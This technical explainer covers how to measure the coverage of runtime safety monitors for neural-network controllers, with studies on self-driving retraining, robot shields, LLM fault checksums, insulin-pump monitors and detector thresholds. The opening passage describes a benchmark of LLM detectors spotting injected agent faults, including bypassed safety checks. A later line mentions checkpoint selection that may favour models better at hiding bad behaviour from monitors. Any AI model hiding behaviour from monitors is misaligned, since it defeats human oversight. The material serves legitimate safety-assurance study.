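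This is a careful design, but one fault-free run per input can't show how much normal runs differ. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't guarantee identical answers, as the 80 answers from Thinking Machines Lab's server show. The benchmark's timings also suggest some variation. When the researchers delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the receiving agent's working time also varied. Several fault-free runs per input would have shown how much of this variation was normal.

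The detectors had to rank the likeliest of eleven answers, the ten fault types and "no fault". Four small models put the right fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of faulty runs, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. A random guess would be right 9% of the time. Results varied greatly between faults:

| Record | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
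| Delayed tool | 0 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Corrupted tool output | 3 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Bypassed safety check | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| No fault, correctly recognised | 1 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

For the faults, the table counts the records in which the detector's top three answers included the right type. A detector that notices a problem but names the wrong fault gets no credit, so these numbers don't measure detection coverage. The detectors also read each record after the run had finished, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an alarm would come in time. The bottom row shows false alarms, and the smallest model reported a fault in nearly every normal run.

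The researchers also gave some detectors the fault-free run for comparison. This raised Qwen3-14B's top-three score by 10.7 percentage points overall, and by 55 points for faults that flood the model with text. It didn't help with bypassed safety checks because the inputs were harmless, so the check approved the request in the fault-free run too and the two records looked the same at that point.

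The detector's answers can vary too. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again on the same records, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. One answer about one record is therefore weak evidence. Repeating the runs would be cheap, since one pass over all 275 records cost $1.91. Repeats would show how reliably the detector recognises each recorded fault, but only tests on new inputs and applications would show whether its average accuracy holds elsewhere.

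## How retraining the controller changes the monitor's coverage

Makers of self-driving cars collect data from their vehicles on the road and keep retraining the networks that drive them. Each round of training can change the monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same, because coverage is an average over the demands that the controller creates, and training changes those demands.

### The demand-mix argument

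Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of accidents when the controller fails to slow for an obstacle ahead, but only 30% when the controller fails to react to a car cutting in, because there is less time to brake. Over a fixed distance, the original controller places 80 demands on the monitor by failing to slow for obstacles and 20 by failing to react to cut-ins. The table compares this controller with two possible retrained versions.

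| Controller | Slow obstacles | Cut-ins | Accidents prevented | Coverage | Accidents remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 78% | 22 |
| Retrained, version A | 10 | 20 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 50% | 15 |
| Retrained, version B | 10 | 35 | 9 + 10.5 = 19.5 | 43% | 25.5 |

Version A makes the car safer even though the monitor's coverage falls by 28 points. Version B creates fewer than half as many demands as the original, yet the car has more accidents. A slow-obstacle demand leads to 0.1 accidents on average and a cut-in demand to 0.7, so one extra cut-in demand adds as many accidents as removing seven slow-obstacle demands prevents.

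In general, retraining makes the car less safe when:

(new demands / old demands) × (1 − new coverage) / (1 − old coverage) > 1

For version B, this is 0.45 × 0.567 / 0.22 = 1.16, or 16% more accidents. The higher the monitor's original coverage, the smaller the drop in coverage that can cancel an improvement. If coverage was 99%, a drop to 98% cancels the benefit of halving the demands.

Popov and Strigini describe the same effect in more detail. In their model, a checker receives the situation and the controller's output as a pair. Two controllers can respond differently to identical traffic, so the checker can receive different pairs. Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage can be defined only for a checker and a controller together.

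They also find that a controller improvement is certain to help the whole system only if it corrects the controller in some situations without making it fail in any where it was right before. Even an ordinary bug fix can make the system worse if it removes failures that the checker caught and introduces one that the checker misses. Retraining adjusts many weights at once, so engineers can rarely show that it hasn't introduced new failures.

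### Five versions of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They saved their driving network at five points in its training, called checkpoints, and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario combined one of 150 routes with one of four traffic levels and one of four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The lidar brake stayed the same throughout.

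Coverage was measured by paired replay, which turns the monitor on and repeats the commands recorded in each unmonitored drive. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard.

The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
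|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 (−42%) | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 (+4%) |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 (−33%) | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 (+14%) |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 (−26%) | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 (+18%) |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 (−26%) | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 (+14%) |

At every traffic level, the fifth version was the safest of the five without the monitor, but the second was the safest with it. A team that measured coverage on the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels. The simulated rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

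With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed less than the first at every level, so training did not make the car steadily more dangerous. The network's own safety didn't improve steadily either, since the third version crashed more than the second.

### How far to trust the result

The drop in coverage is convincing, although Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each run could contain at most one crash, so each version had at most 600 crashes per traffic level. Even if only half the runs ended in a crash, the drop from 0.75 to 0.60 would be about four standard errors, assuming independent runs.

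The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. The 18% increase with twice as many vehicles would be only about 1.6 standard errors, even if all 600 runs had ended in a crash. Averaged over the four levels, the increase is 13%, or at most about 2.4 standard errors.

The size of the drop may also vary a lot between experiments. In an earlier version of the study, which Terrosi and colleagues presented in February 2021, coverage fell only from 0.82 at the second checkpoint to 0.74 at the fifth. The 2022 paper proposes repeating the training many times to find out how often coverage falls and by how much. A harder mix of demands is a plausible explanation for the drop, but nobody has checked it directly, since the paper doesn't break coverage down by type of hazard.

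The researchers stress that their car was immature. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres, which gave them plenty of crashes to count but is far more often than a real product would crash. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles.

The crash figures also leave out any accidents that the monitor would cause, even though its false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8% between the first and fifth versions at the two levels with more vehicles. On a real road, a better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake dangerously hard.

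### Can engineers assess the monitor separately?

These results suggest that engineers can't measure an unchanging monitor's coverage once and reuse it in the accident-rate formula with each new controller's rate of demands. Terrosi and colleagues call this plan illusory and conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

A more cautious version of the plan uses the monitor's coverage for the type of demand it handles worst. In the earlier example, that is 30%, so version B's 45 demands can lead to at most 45 × 0.7 = 31.5 accidents on average, whatever the mix of demand types. The actual average is 25.5. The bound requires a complete list of demand types and assumes that retraining does not change the monitor's coverage within each type.

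That assumption may fail. For example, a retrained controller might approach slow obstacles faster than before, and the monitor would then prevent fewer than 90% of those accidents.

### A robot shield that worked better after retraining

There seems to be no direct replication of the driving study, but an experiment with robot arms includes a similar comparison. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield for a network that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The shield predicts where the gripper and any object it is carrying will go, and blocks movements that would bring them too close to an obstacle. The researchers tested it in 900 simulated episodes with the original network and 900 with a version retrained on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movements.

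The shield's coverage, meaning the share of violations it removed, rose from 68% to 88% after the network was retrained. The original network broke a safety rule in 71.1% of episodes without the shield and 22.7% with it. For the retrained network, the figures were 52.6% and 6.1%. A different shield removed 30% of the original network's violations and 28% of the retrained network's.

These percentages only approximate mitigation coverage because Wang and colleagues compared violation rates with and without the shield and did not replay recorded runs. Any violations that the shield caused therefore offset some of those it prevented.

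The results also show why knowing the new demand mix may not be enough to predict the new coverage. The episodes fell into six groups, covering two types of task at three difficulty levels. If the shield had removed the same share of violations in each group as before, the retrained network's mix of violations would have lowered the overall share slightly, from 68% to 67%. The rise to 88% therefore came from changes within the groups. The share removed rose from 55% to 96% in one group and fell from 73% to zero in another, although the retrained network had only about seven violations in the latter.

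*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that one unchanged safety filter reduced a weak robot controller's failures and rarely interfered with a strong one. The paper suggests that developers could improve a controller without changing its filter. This is compatible with the driving study, since a team that keeps the same monitor may still need to measure its coverage again.

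### Training with the monitor switched on

In the driving study, the network learned without the monitor. Developers can also leave the monitor on during training, so that the controller learns to work with it.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tried this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the whole path without breaking them. A safety filter corrected any command that would lead to a violation, and each correction reduced the drone's reward during training. The table shows average scores out of 250 for how closely the drone followed the path.

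| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 200 | 222 |
| With filter, small penalty for corrections | 213 | 11 |
| With filter, penalty 100 times larger | 211 | 211 |

With a small penalty, the drone became so dependent on the filter that it could hardly fly without it. The larger penalty fixed this, but the drone still broke the safety limits when the researchers removed the filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training makes only the filtered commands safe, so the filter has to stay on in service.

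A controller that depends on its monitor can raise the monitor's coverage without making the car safer. Suppose one controller creates 20 demands and its monitor handles half of them, while another creates 1,000 and its monitor handles 99%. If every unhandled demand causes an accident, both cars have ten accidents. Engineers comparing controllers trained in different ways should therefore compare accident rates for the whole car.

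Training with the monitor also makes the monitor harder to change later. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter, and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. Those tactics may not work with a different filter, so engineers who replace the filter should test it with the controller again, even though the controller is the same.

### Training on the monitor's alarms

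Another approach uses the monitor's alarms to choose what the controller learns next. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a system that switches to a backup when its neural controller becomes unsafe, and retrains that controller during operation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses the situations that a monitor flags as new training data.

Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on alarms would reduce coverage even further. It could, judging by the first example, where the original controller created 78 demands that the monitor handled and 22 that it didn't. Suppose the monitor raised no alarm for those 22, and retraining on the alarms removed the other 78. Coverage would fall from 78% to zero, and there would still be 22 accidents. Without the monitor, the retrained controller would cause 78% fewer accidents than the original, but with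 the monitor, the car would be no safer than before.

Engineers can reduce this problem by also training on accidents that the monitor missed in simulation. They need to keep a separate set of demands for testing, because a controller may learn to avoid the accidents it trained on without becoming safer elsewhere.

Choosing between checkpoints can have a similar effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that developers who prefer checkpoints with fewer alarms might accidentally pick one that hides bad behaviour better, but expects the effect to be minor in practice.

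### What to do at each model update

The following steps apply when only the network's weights have changed. A new compiler or changes to the code also require the checks described earlier for a new software configuration.

1. Replay the stored demands. Use the recorded commands from earlier controllers, with the monitor on. The monitor should perform as well as before, apart from normal variation between runs. If it does worse, something else has changed, such as the time it has to wait for a shared processor. This step tests the monitor but not the new controller, because the commands come from the old ones.

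2. Check the monitor's assumptions about the vehicle, since new weights often arrive together with other changes. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle whose shield calculated stopping distance from its mass and braking force. When they made the vehicle heavier or its brakes weaker without updating the shield, it hit obstacles. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions.

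3. Run the new controller from the same starting points as the stored demands, without the monitor. This shows which of the old hazards it now avoids. Include scenarios that the old controller handled safely, and look for any in which the new one crashes. If traffic varies between runs, use several random seeds for each scenario.

4. Generate new demands by running the new controller without the monitor in fresh scenarios, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service. The stored demands cannot replace these, because they come from situations that were difficult for earlier controllers. This step becomes more expensive as the controller improves, since halving its rate of demands doubles the driving needed to collect the same number.

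5. Compare the demand mix. Count each type of demand per kilometre, because a type's share can rise simply because the others have become rarer. An increase in a type that the monitor handles badly is a warning sign even if the total has fallen. Small counts are not conclusive, though. The rise from 20 to 35 cut-ins in the first example is only about two standard errors.

6. Measure coverage on the new demands by paired replay, and compare it with a prediction that combines the old coverage for each type with the new mix. If the two differ clearly, as with 67% and 88% for the robot shield, the controller's behaviour has changed within the types. The team then has to replace the old coverage figures for each type or divide the demands more finely.

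7. Test the whole car with the monitor active from start to finish, using both the old and the new controller in the same random scenarios. Paired replay cannot replace this test, because it stops once the car has avoided the recorded crash. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) points out that an intervention puts the system on a new path, where it may meet hazards that it would otherwise have avoided. Count every accident, including those that the monitor causes, and use a non-inferiority test to check that the accident rate has not risen by more than the team can accept.

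8. Report how much the monitor interferes as well as how much it protects. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for the whole system: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost to unnecessary interventions. The number of interventions alone is a poor measure. When Stolz and colleagues made their vehicle lighter, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often.

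9. Save the new demands for the next update, with the version of the controller that produced them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also recommends recording any interventions that contributed to the training or to the choice of update. The next team will then know which demands the controller has already learned from and can leave them out of its test set.

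## What tests have found for monitors of neural networks

The lidar brake's coverage depended on which version of the driving network it protected. Figures for other monitors depend just as much on which faults the researchers injected and what they counted. Each of the five percentages below measures something different, so they can't be compared directly.

| Monitor | What went wrong | What the researchers counted | Result | False alarms |
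|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check and test pictures for an image classifier | Permanently flipped bits in weights | Wrong answers caught | 99.67% | Almost none without a fault |
| The same | The same | Harmful faults found | 92.5% | The same |
| Safety rules for an insulin pump | Temporary errors in the controller's variables | Hazards prevented | 54% | 12% of runs |
| Mission monitor for a simulated car | Faulty high-level commands | Faults detected | 59% | 1–11% of acceptable commands |
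| Image checks for a pedestrian detector | Disturbed camera images | Accidents prevented | 50% | 80% less driving time |

### Hardware faults inside a network

To set up a range check, engineers record how large the values inside a network become in fault-free runs and set the limit some way above that. The check needs little computing time, but it misses bit flips that leave the values within the limit.

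An online test can find some hardware faults. The system stores a few inputs together with the fault-free network's answers, and runs the inputs again while it is in service. If an answer has changed, something in the memory or the processor is faulty. This works for permanent faults, such as a memory bit that is stuck at 1, because they are still there when the test runs. The test misses a brief fault that corrupts one calculation and is gone before the test runs.

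Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, combined the two methods in ResNet-20, a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes such as dogs and cars. They injected 4,160 faults, each a permanent flip of one random bit in one random weight. Their range check adds up the outputs of each layer and stops the classification if the sum is more than six standard deviations above a fault-free average. Otherwise, the system compares the network's scores for its two most likely answers. If the scores are close, as they are for about 5.5% of pictures, a small error could change the answer, so the system runs its stored test pictures.

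Only about 2.2% of the classifications made with a flipped bit differed from the fault-free answer, and the range check caught 98.6% of those. The paper's results show that the 1.4% it missed is a share of wrong answers, although the abstract describes it as a share of critical faults. The range check found only 17% of the 645 faults that changed any answer.

| Test pictures | Wrong answers caught | Harmful faults found | Extra classifications |
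|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 17.22% | None |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.67% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

The two middle columns differ so much because a few faults cause nearly all the wrong answers. If the researchers ran every fault on all 2,000 pictures in each validation set, the roughly 111 faults that the range check found changed about 1,600 answers each, while the other 534 changed about five each. Engineers need the 99.67% to know how often a fault leads to an uncaught wrong answer, and the 92.5% to know whether the system will detect damaged memory.

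With 645 faults, the margin of error on the 92.5% is about two percentage points. The margin on the 99.67% is harder to estimate, because thousands of wrong answers with the same cause are not independent. The researchers measured coverage on the same 4,160 faults they had used to choose the test pictures, so coverage might be lower on a fresh sample. The results apply only to 32-bit weights. Turco and colleagues are still developing a version for networks with smaller number formats.

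### Checksums and bounds in language models

Most of a large language model's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test each multiplication. Suppose one matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the other is the single column (5, 6). The results are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the column gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6, which is also 56. If a flipped bit changes the 39 to 7, the results add up to 24, and the mismatch reveals the fault. In practice, checksums need a tolerance because rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without a fault.

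A check that needs less computation uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits each result to the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of (3, 4) is 5 and that of (5, 6) is about 7.8, so the result cannot exceed 39.1. This bound would catch a flip that changes 39 to 55 but not one that changes it to 7. The bound is tight here because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For most vectors it would be much looser.

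Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues compared the checksum and the bound in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, 2026). They flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the output of a randomly chosen layer, and counted silent corruption whenever the model's text differed from that of a fault-free run. They did 8,000 runs with faults for each combination of model, question set and check. Neither check raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. The checksum slowed the models by about 6 to 13%, and the bound slowed them by less than 5%.

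On average, the bound detected 99% as many faults as the checksum, so if the checksum caught half the faults, the bound would catch 49.5% of them. Both checks missed some flips that changed the text, including flips in the least significant bits. Such small errors matter partly because a language model stores intermediate results and reuses them for later words. When the researchers made the model recalculate these results each time, fewer faults changed the text.

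The bound did much worse on Mixtral, where it detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum. Mixtral sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised subnetworks. A small calculation called the router gate chooses the subnetworks, and a slight error can change the choice. Tests on the other four models alone would not have revealed this weakness.

These checks would also perform differently on the ResNet-20 faults, which were all permanent faults in memory. The example checksum multiplies by the weights as they are in memory, so a weight that is already wrong changes both totals equally and the check passes. Altenbernd and colleagues injected their faults after the multiplication, where this cannot happen. *ReaLM* (2025), another study of language models, leaves out permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect, and memory faults because error correction can handle them.

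### An artificial pancreas

When a monitor supervises a controller, researchers can measure both whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the alarm prevents harm. An artificial pancreas reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose and sets the dose of an insulin pump. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, simulated 20 patients, ten in each of two simulators, for about 12 hours at a time. The controllers were conventional programs, and some of the monitors were neural networks.

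Zhou and colleagues injected 882 faults per patient. A fault might freeze a glucose reading or set the dose to its maximum for a while. They kept the wrong values within the permitted range, so a simple range check would have missed them. With the first controller, an open-source program called OpenAPS, 33.9% of the runs led to dangerously high or low glucose, and the share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across patients. The researchers call this share "hazard coverage", but it describes the controller and the faults, not how well a monitor works.

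The researchers' own monitor uses rules that depend on the patient's state. For instance, one rule forbids reducing insulin when glucose is above target and rising while the insulin in the body is low and falling. The researchers based the form of each rule on medical knowledge and fitted its limits to each patient using runs with injected faults. They compared these rules with several other monitors, including a decision tree and a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

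| Monitor | Hazardous runs missed | False-alarm rate by run | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with fitted limits | Under 1% | 12% | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | Under 1% | 56% | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 2% | 25% | 39.0% | 177 |

The detection and false-alarm columns are for OpenAPS. All three monitors detected nearly every hazard, but the best prevented only about half. One reason is that the pump can add or withhold insulin but cannot remove what is already in the body. All the monitors also used the same simple response, which gave either no insulin or a fixed maximum dose.

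The false alarms caused harm because each one changed the patient's dose. The OpenAPS runs contained about 2,990 hazards. If the last two columns also come from those runs, the decision tree's 227 new hazards reduce its net benefit from 40% to 33%.

Early warning was necessary to prevent hazards but did not guarantee it. The fitted rules warned of a hazard about two hours ahead on average. A monitor that predicted the next glucose value from a model of the body gave at least 1.6 hours less warning than the rules and prevented only 4.3% of hazards. The decision tree warned earliest but prevented fewer hazards than the rules.

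The monitors' results also depended on the simulator. The neural network missed 3% of hazards with OpenAPS and 45% with the other controller and simulator, measured over short time windows. A monitor based on general medical guidelines missed 32% in the first simulator, with few false alarms. It missed none in the second, but only because it raised an alarm almost constantly. Even the fitted rules did worse with one set of limits for all patients. For the three patients reported, the share of missed hazards rose from at most 2% to between 21% and 28%.

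Zhou and colleagues assumed that the monitor received correct glucose readings. Their results therefore don't cover faulty sensors, which could mislead the controller and the monitor at the same time.

### A car that drives safely to the wrong place

A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, for example by skipping a required stop or entering a closed area. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faults of this kind into the high-level commands of a simulated car. Their monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. They tested each monitor in 108 runs with faults.

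| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Collision monitor with a backup controller | 0% | 44% |
| Mission monitor that checks only the present state | 41% | 44% |
| Mission monitor that looks ahead | 59% | 73% |

The collision monitor has no information about stops or closed areas, so its score of zero is not evidence that it is bad at preventing collisions. The monitor in the next row, which checks only the present state, detected 41% of the faults but saved no missions on balance, because it often reacted after the mission had become difficult to rescue.

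The 59% is also hard to use as a coverage figure. With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions despite the faults, so many of the faults may have needed no alarm. The drop in failed missions from 56% to 27% is more informative. The stated margins of eight or nine percentage points are probably too narrow, since the 108 runs used only three random seeds and three layouts of the required stops.

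Looking further ahead made the alarms more useful but not more frequent. By a separate measure of detection, the monitor detected 97% of faults when it looked one step ahead and 75% when it looked eight steps ahead. But the car completed 52% of its missions with the one-step setting and 73% with the eight-step setting, so the setting with the highest detection rate had the lowest completion rate.

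On fault-free drives, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The rate did not rise or fall steadily as the monitor looked further ahead. The estimates are also weak, since the averages for these drives are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six drives per setting.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions. The monitor had activated the backup controller in all 30, and detection was late or absent in only nine. A better detector would therefore help less than a backup controller that could plan a new route.

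The researchers also ran a small test with a learned controller, using 36 runs per method. The monitor raised the share of completed missions from 28% to 75% and detected 89% of the faults. The difference between 59% and 89% is another reason to measure a monitor together with its controller, although the two tests used different numbers of runs.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A network can misread a picture even when nothing is broken. Researchers can't cause this kind of error by injecting a fault, so they add fog or noise to the picture, make tiny changes to it designed to fool the network, or show the network an object from a class it never learned.

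Two families of monitors are designed to recognise such situations. Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar inputs. Some record the range of values that each class produces in a hidden layer during training, and raise an alarm when a new picture produces values outside that range. Uncertainty detectors estimate how likely the network's answer is to be wrong. The simplest uses the network's own confidence score. Others compare the answers of several separately trained networks, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and check whether its answer changes. Both of these methods take longer because each picture needs several calculations.

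In an early benchmark from 2021, Ferreira and colleagues tested three detectors on 79 sets of pictures and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. With a network trained on German traffic signs, one detector missed 11% of the Belgian signs it was meant to catch and wrongly rejected 61% of the German ones. Another caught all the Belgian signs but rejected 99% of the German ones.

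The detectors also made the classifier worse on ordinary pictures. Ferreira and colleagues used a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adding a detector that cancelled suspicious answers reduced the network's score on the German signs from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs can be a mediocre safety monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using a network that classified 93.7% of its test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. No brightness level obviously separates usual pictures from unusual ones.

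Suppose a detector is given 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 with double brightness, and flags exactly the brightened ones. It scores 100% at detecting unusual inputs. But the network gets 63 original and 196 brightened pictures wrong, so the detector catches 196 of the 259 wrong answers, or 76%. It also rejects 804 of the 1,741 correct answers, or 46%.

Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors on whether they reject the network's wrong answers, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They compared six monitors on 27 sets of unusual pictures and two types of network. Good results at detecting unusual inputs could make a system seem safer than it was, and did not show which monitor was best at detecting errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers left out the training pictures that the network got wrong, so that the monitors did not learn to treat those pictures as normal.

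Later work has built on this distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers, regardless of how familiar the image looks. In their 2026 runway study, Dario and colleagues use three monitors in sequence. One checks that the aircraft is within the planned approach, another checks that the image resembles the training data, and the last looks for signs of error inside the network. The approach check uses only position and orientation, so by design it catches none of the faults that the researchers create by adding noise to the image.

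*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. The monitor looks for the features that the network normally relies on and discards the prediction if they are missing. This could catch cases where an image looks normal but the network makes a confident prediction for the wrong reasons.

A common published score for these detectors is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. This score does not depend on an alarm threshold, so it does not show how many errors a deployed monitor would catch. Another common score is the share of bad inputs caught when the detector accepts 95% of good ones. For a car that processes ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean a false alarm every two seconds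 on average.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin and colleagues, whose pedestrian tests appear in the last row of the first table, proposed three measures that can be applied to any of these monitors. Engineers first give every outcome a safety score and a score for progress with the task. They then average over all inputs:

safety gained = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

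hazard remaining = average of (safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor)

availability lost = average of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

The first two add up to the hazard that existed without the monitor. The share of that hazard that the monitor removes is therefore:

share removed = safety gained / (safety gained + hazard remaining)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 road signs and gets 100 wrong. A monitor rejects 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer scores 0 for safety and everything else scores 1, the average is 0.90 without the monitor, 0.97 with it and 1 for a perfect network. The safety gained is 0.07 and the hazard remaining is 0.03, so the monitor removes 70% of the hazard. If rejecting a right answer scores 0 for progress and everything else scores 1, the availability lost is 90 / 1,000 = 0.09.

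The share of hazard a monitor removes can differ from the share of mistakes it catches, because some mistakes are more dangerous than others. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit, for example, is more dangerous than confusing two speed limits. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes. Ten are dangerous and count for 1 point of hazard each, and the other 90 count for 0.1 each, so the total is 10 + 9 = 19 points. If the monitor catches 70 of the mistakes, two dangerous and 68 mild, it removes 2 + 6.8 = 8.8 points, or 46% of the hazard.

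A monitor can even reduce safety, because a false alarm may cause harm. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network proposes landing spots, and a monitor checks each one again at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

The monitor removed 81% of the hazard, as measured by the unsafe spots it rejected. It removed only 34% (0.108 / (0.108 + 0.212)) when measured by comparing the spots the drone would choose with and without the monitor. The second figure is lower partly because rejecting a good spot sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

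Engineers still choose the scores, and the inputs have to represent the conditions in service. Tests on stored images can also miss hazards that develop over time. In their survey of perception monitors, Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that tests on individual images missed.

### Setting the alarm threshold from known failures

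Most of these detectors produce a suspicion score, and engineers have to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. Conformal methods choose it in a way that limits the average miss rate, whatever the shape of the score's distribution. Conformal prediction is usually a way of producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. That is not a limit on missed failures. To get one, engineers have to calibrate the threshold on failures:

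1. Collect n cases in which the network was wrong. Neither the network nor the monitor may have used them in training.
2. Calculate the monitor's suspicion score for each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the largest acceptable miss rate, α, and calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm for any score at or above it.

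For example, with 199 known failures and a limit of 5%, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

The only assumption is that the next failure comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, so that any order of the 200 scores is equally likely. The new failure's score is then equally likely to have any rank. The monitor misses the failure only if that score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10 / 200, or 5%. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

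The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 failures that the team might have collected. With a particular set, the true miss rate could be 3% or 8%, and it exceeds 5% almost half the time. A team that wants more confidence can lower the threshold. If it uses the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest, it can be about 97% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%.

An average miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration failures, because k must be at least 1. Even with 999, there is a 37% chance that the miss rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 failures, the same number needed to demonstrate 99.9% coverage without a miss. The two calculations are the same because the team sets the threshold at the lowest score and so misses none of the calibration failures.

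The method does not limit false alarms. If the suspicion scores were random, a threshold that caught 95% of failures would also reject 95% of correct answers. Engineers need to measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set of correct answers. If the rate is too high, they need a better monitor rather than a different threshold.

The limit no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the team collected its failures in daylight, when the monitor misses 5% of them, but the monitor misses 30% at night. If half of all failures now happen at night, the miss rate is 17.5%, and the team can't see this from the calculation. Retraining the network can also invalidate the limit, because the new version may fail on different inputs. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and failures from consecutive frames of one drive are not.

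If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the calibration failures, but only for conditions that the set already includes.

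## Using a coverage figure in a safety case

Regulators and customers usually see a coverage figure in a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The main claim might be that a car causes at most one serious accident per million hours, supported by narrower claims about the controller, the monitor and the brakes.

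Engineers can use coverage as a parameter in a risk model, as in the accident-rate formula. To do this, they need a random sample of faults, weighted by how often each occurs in service, and a lower confidence limit on coverage.

A standard may also require a minimum level of coverage. The measurement then has to follow the standard's definition, which may leave out much of what goes wrong in a learned controller.

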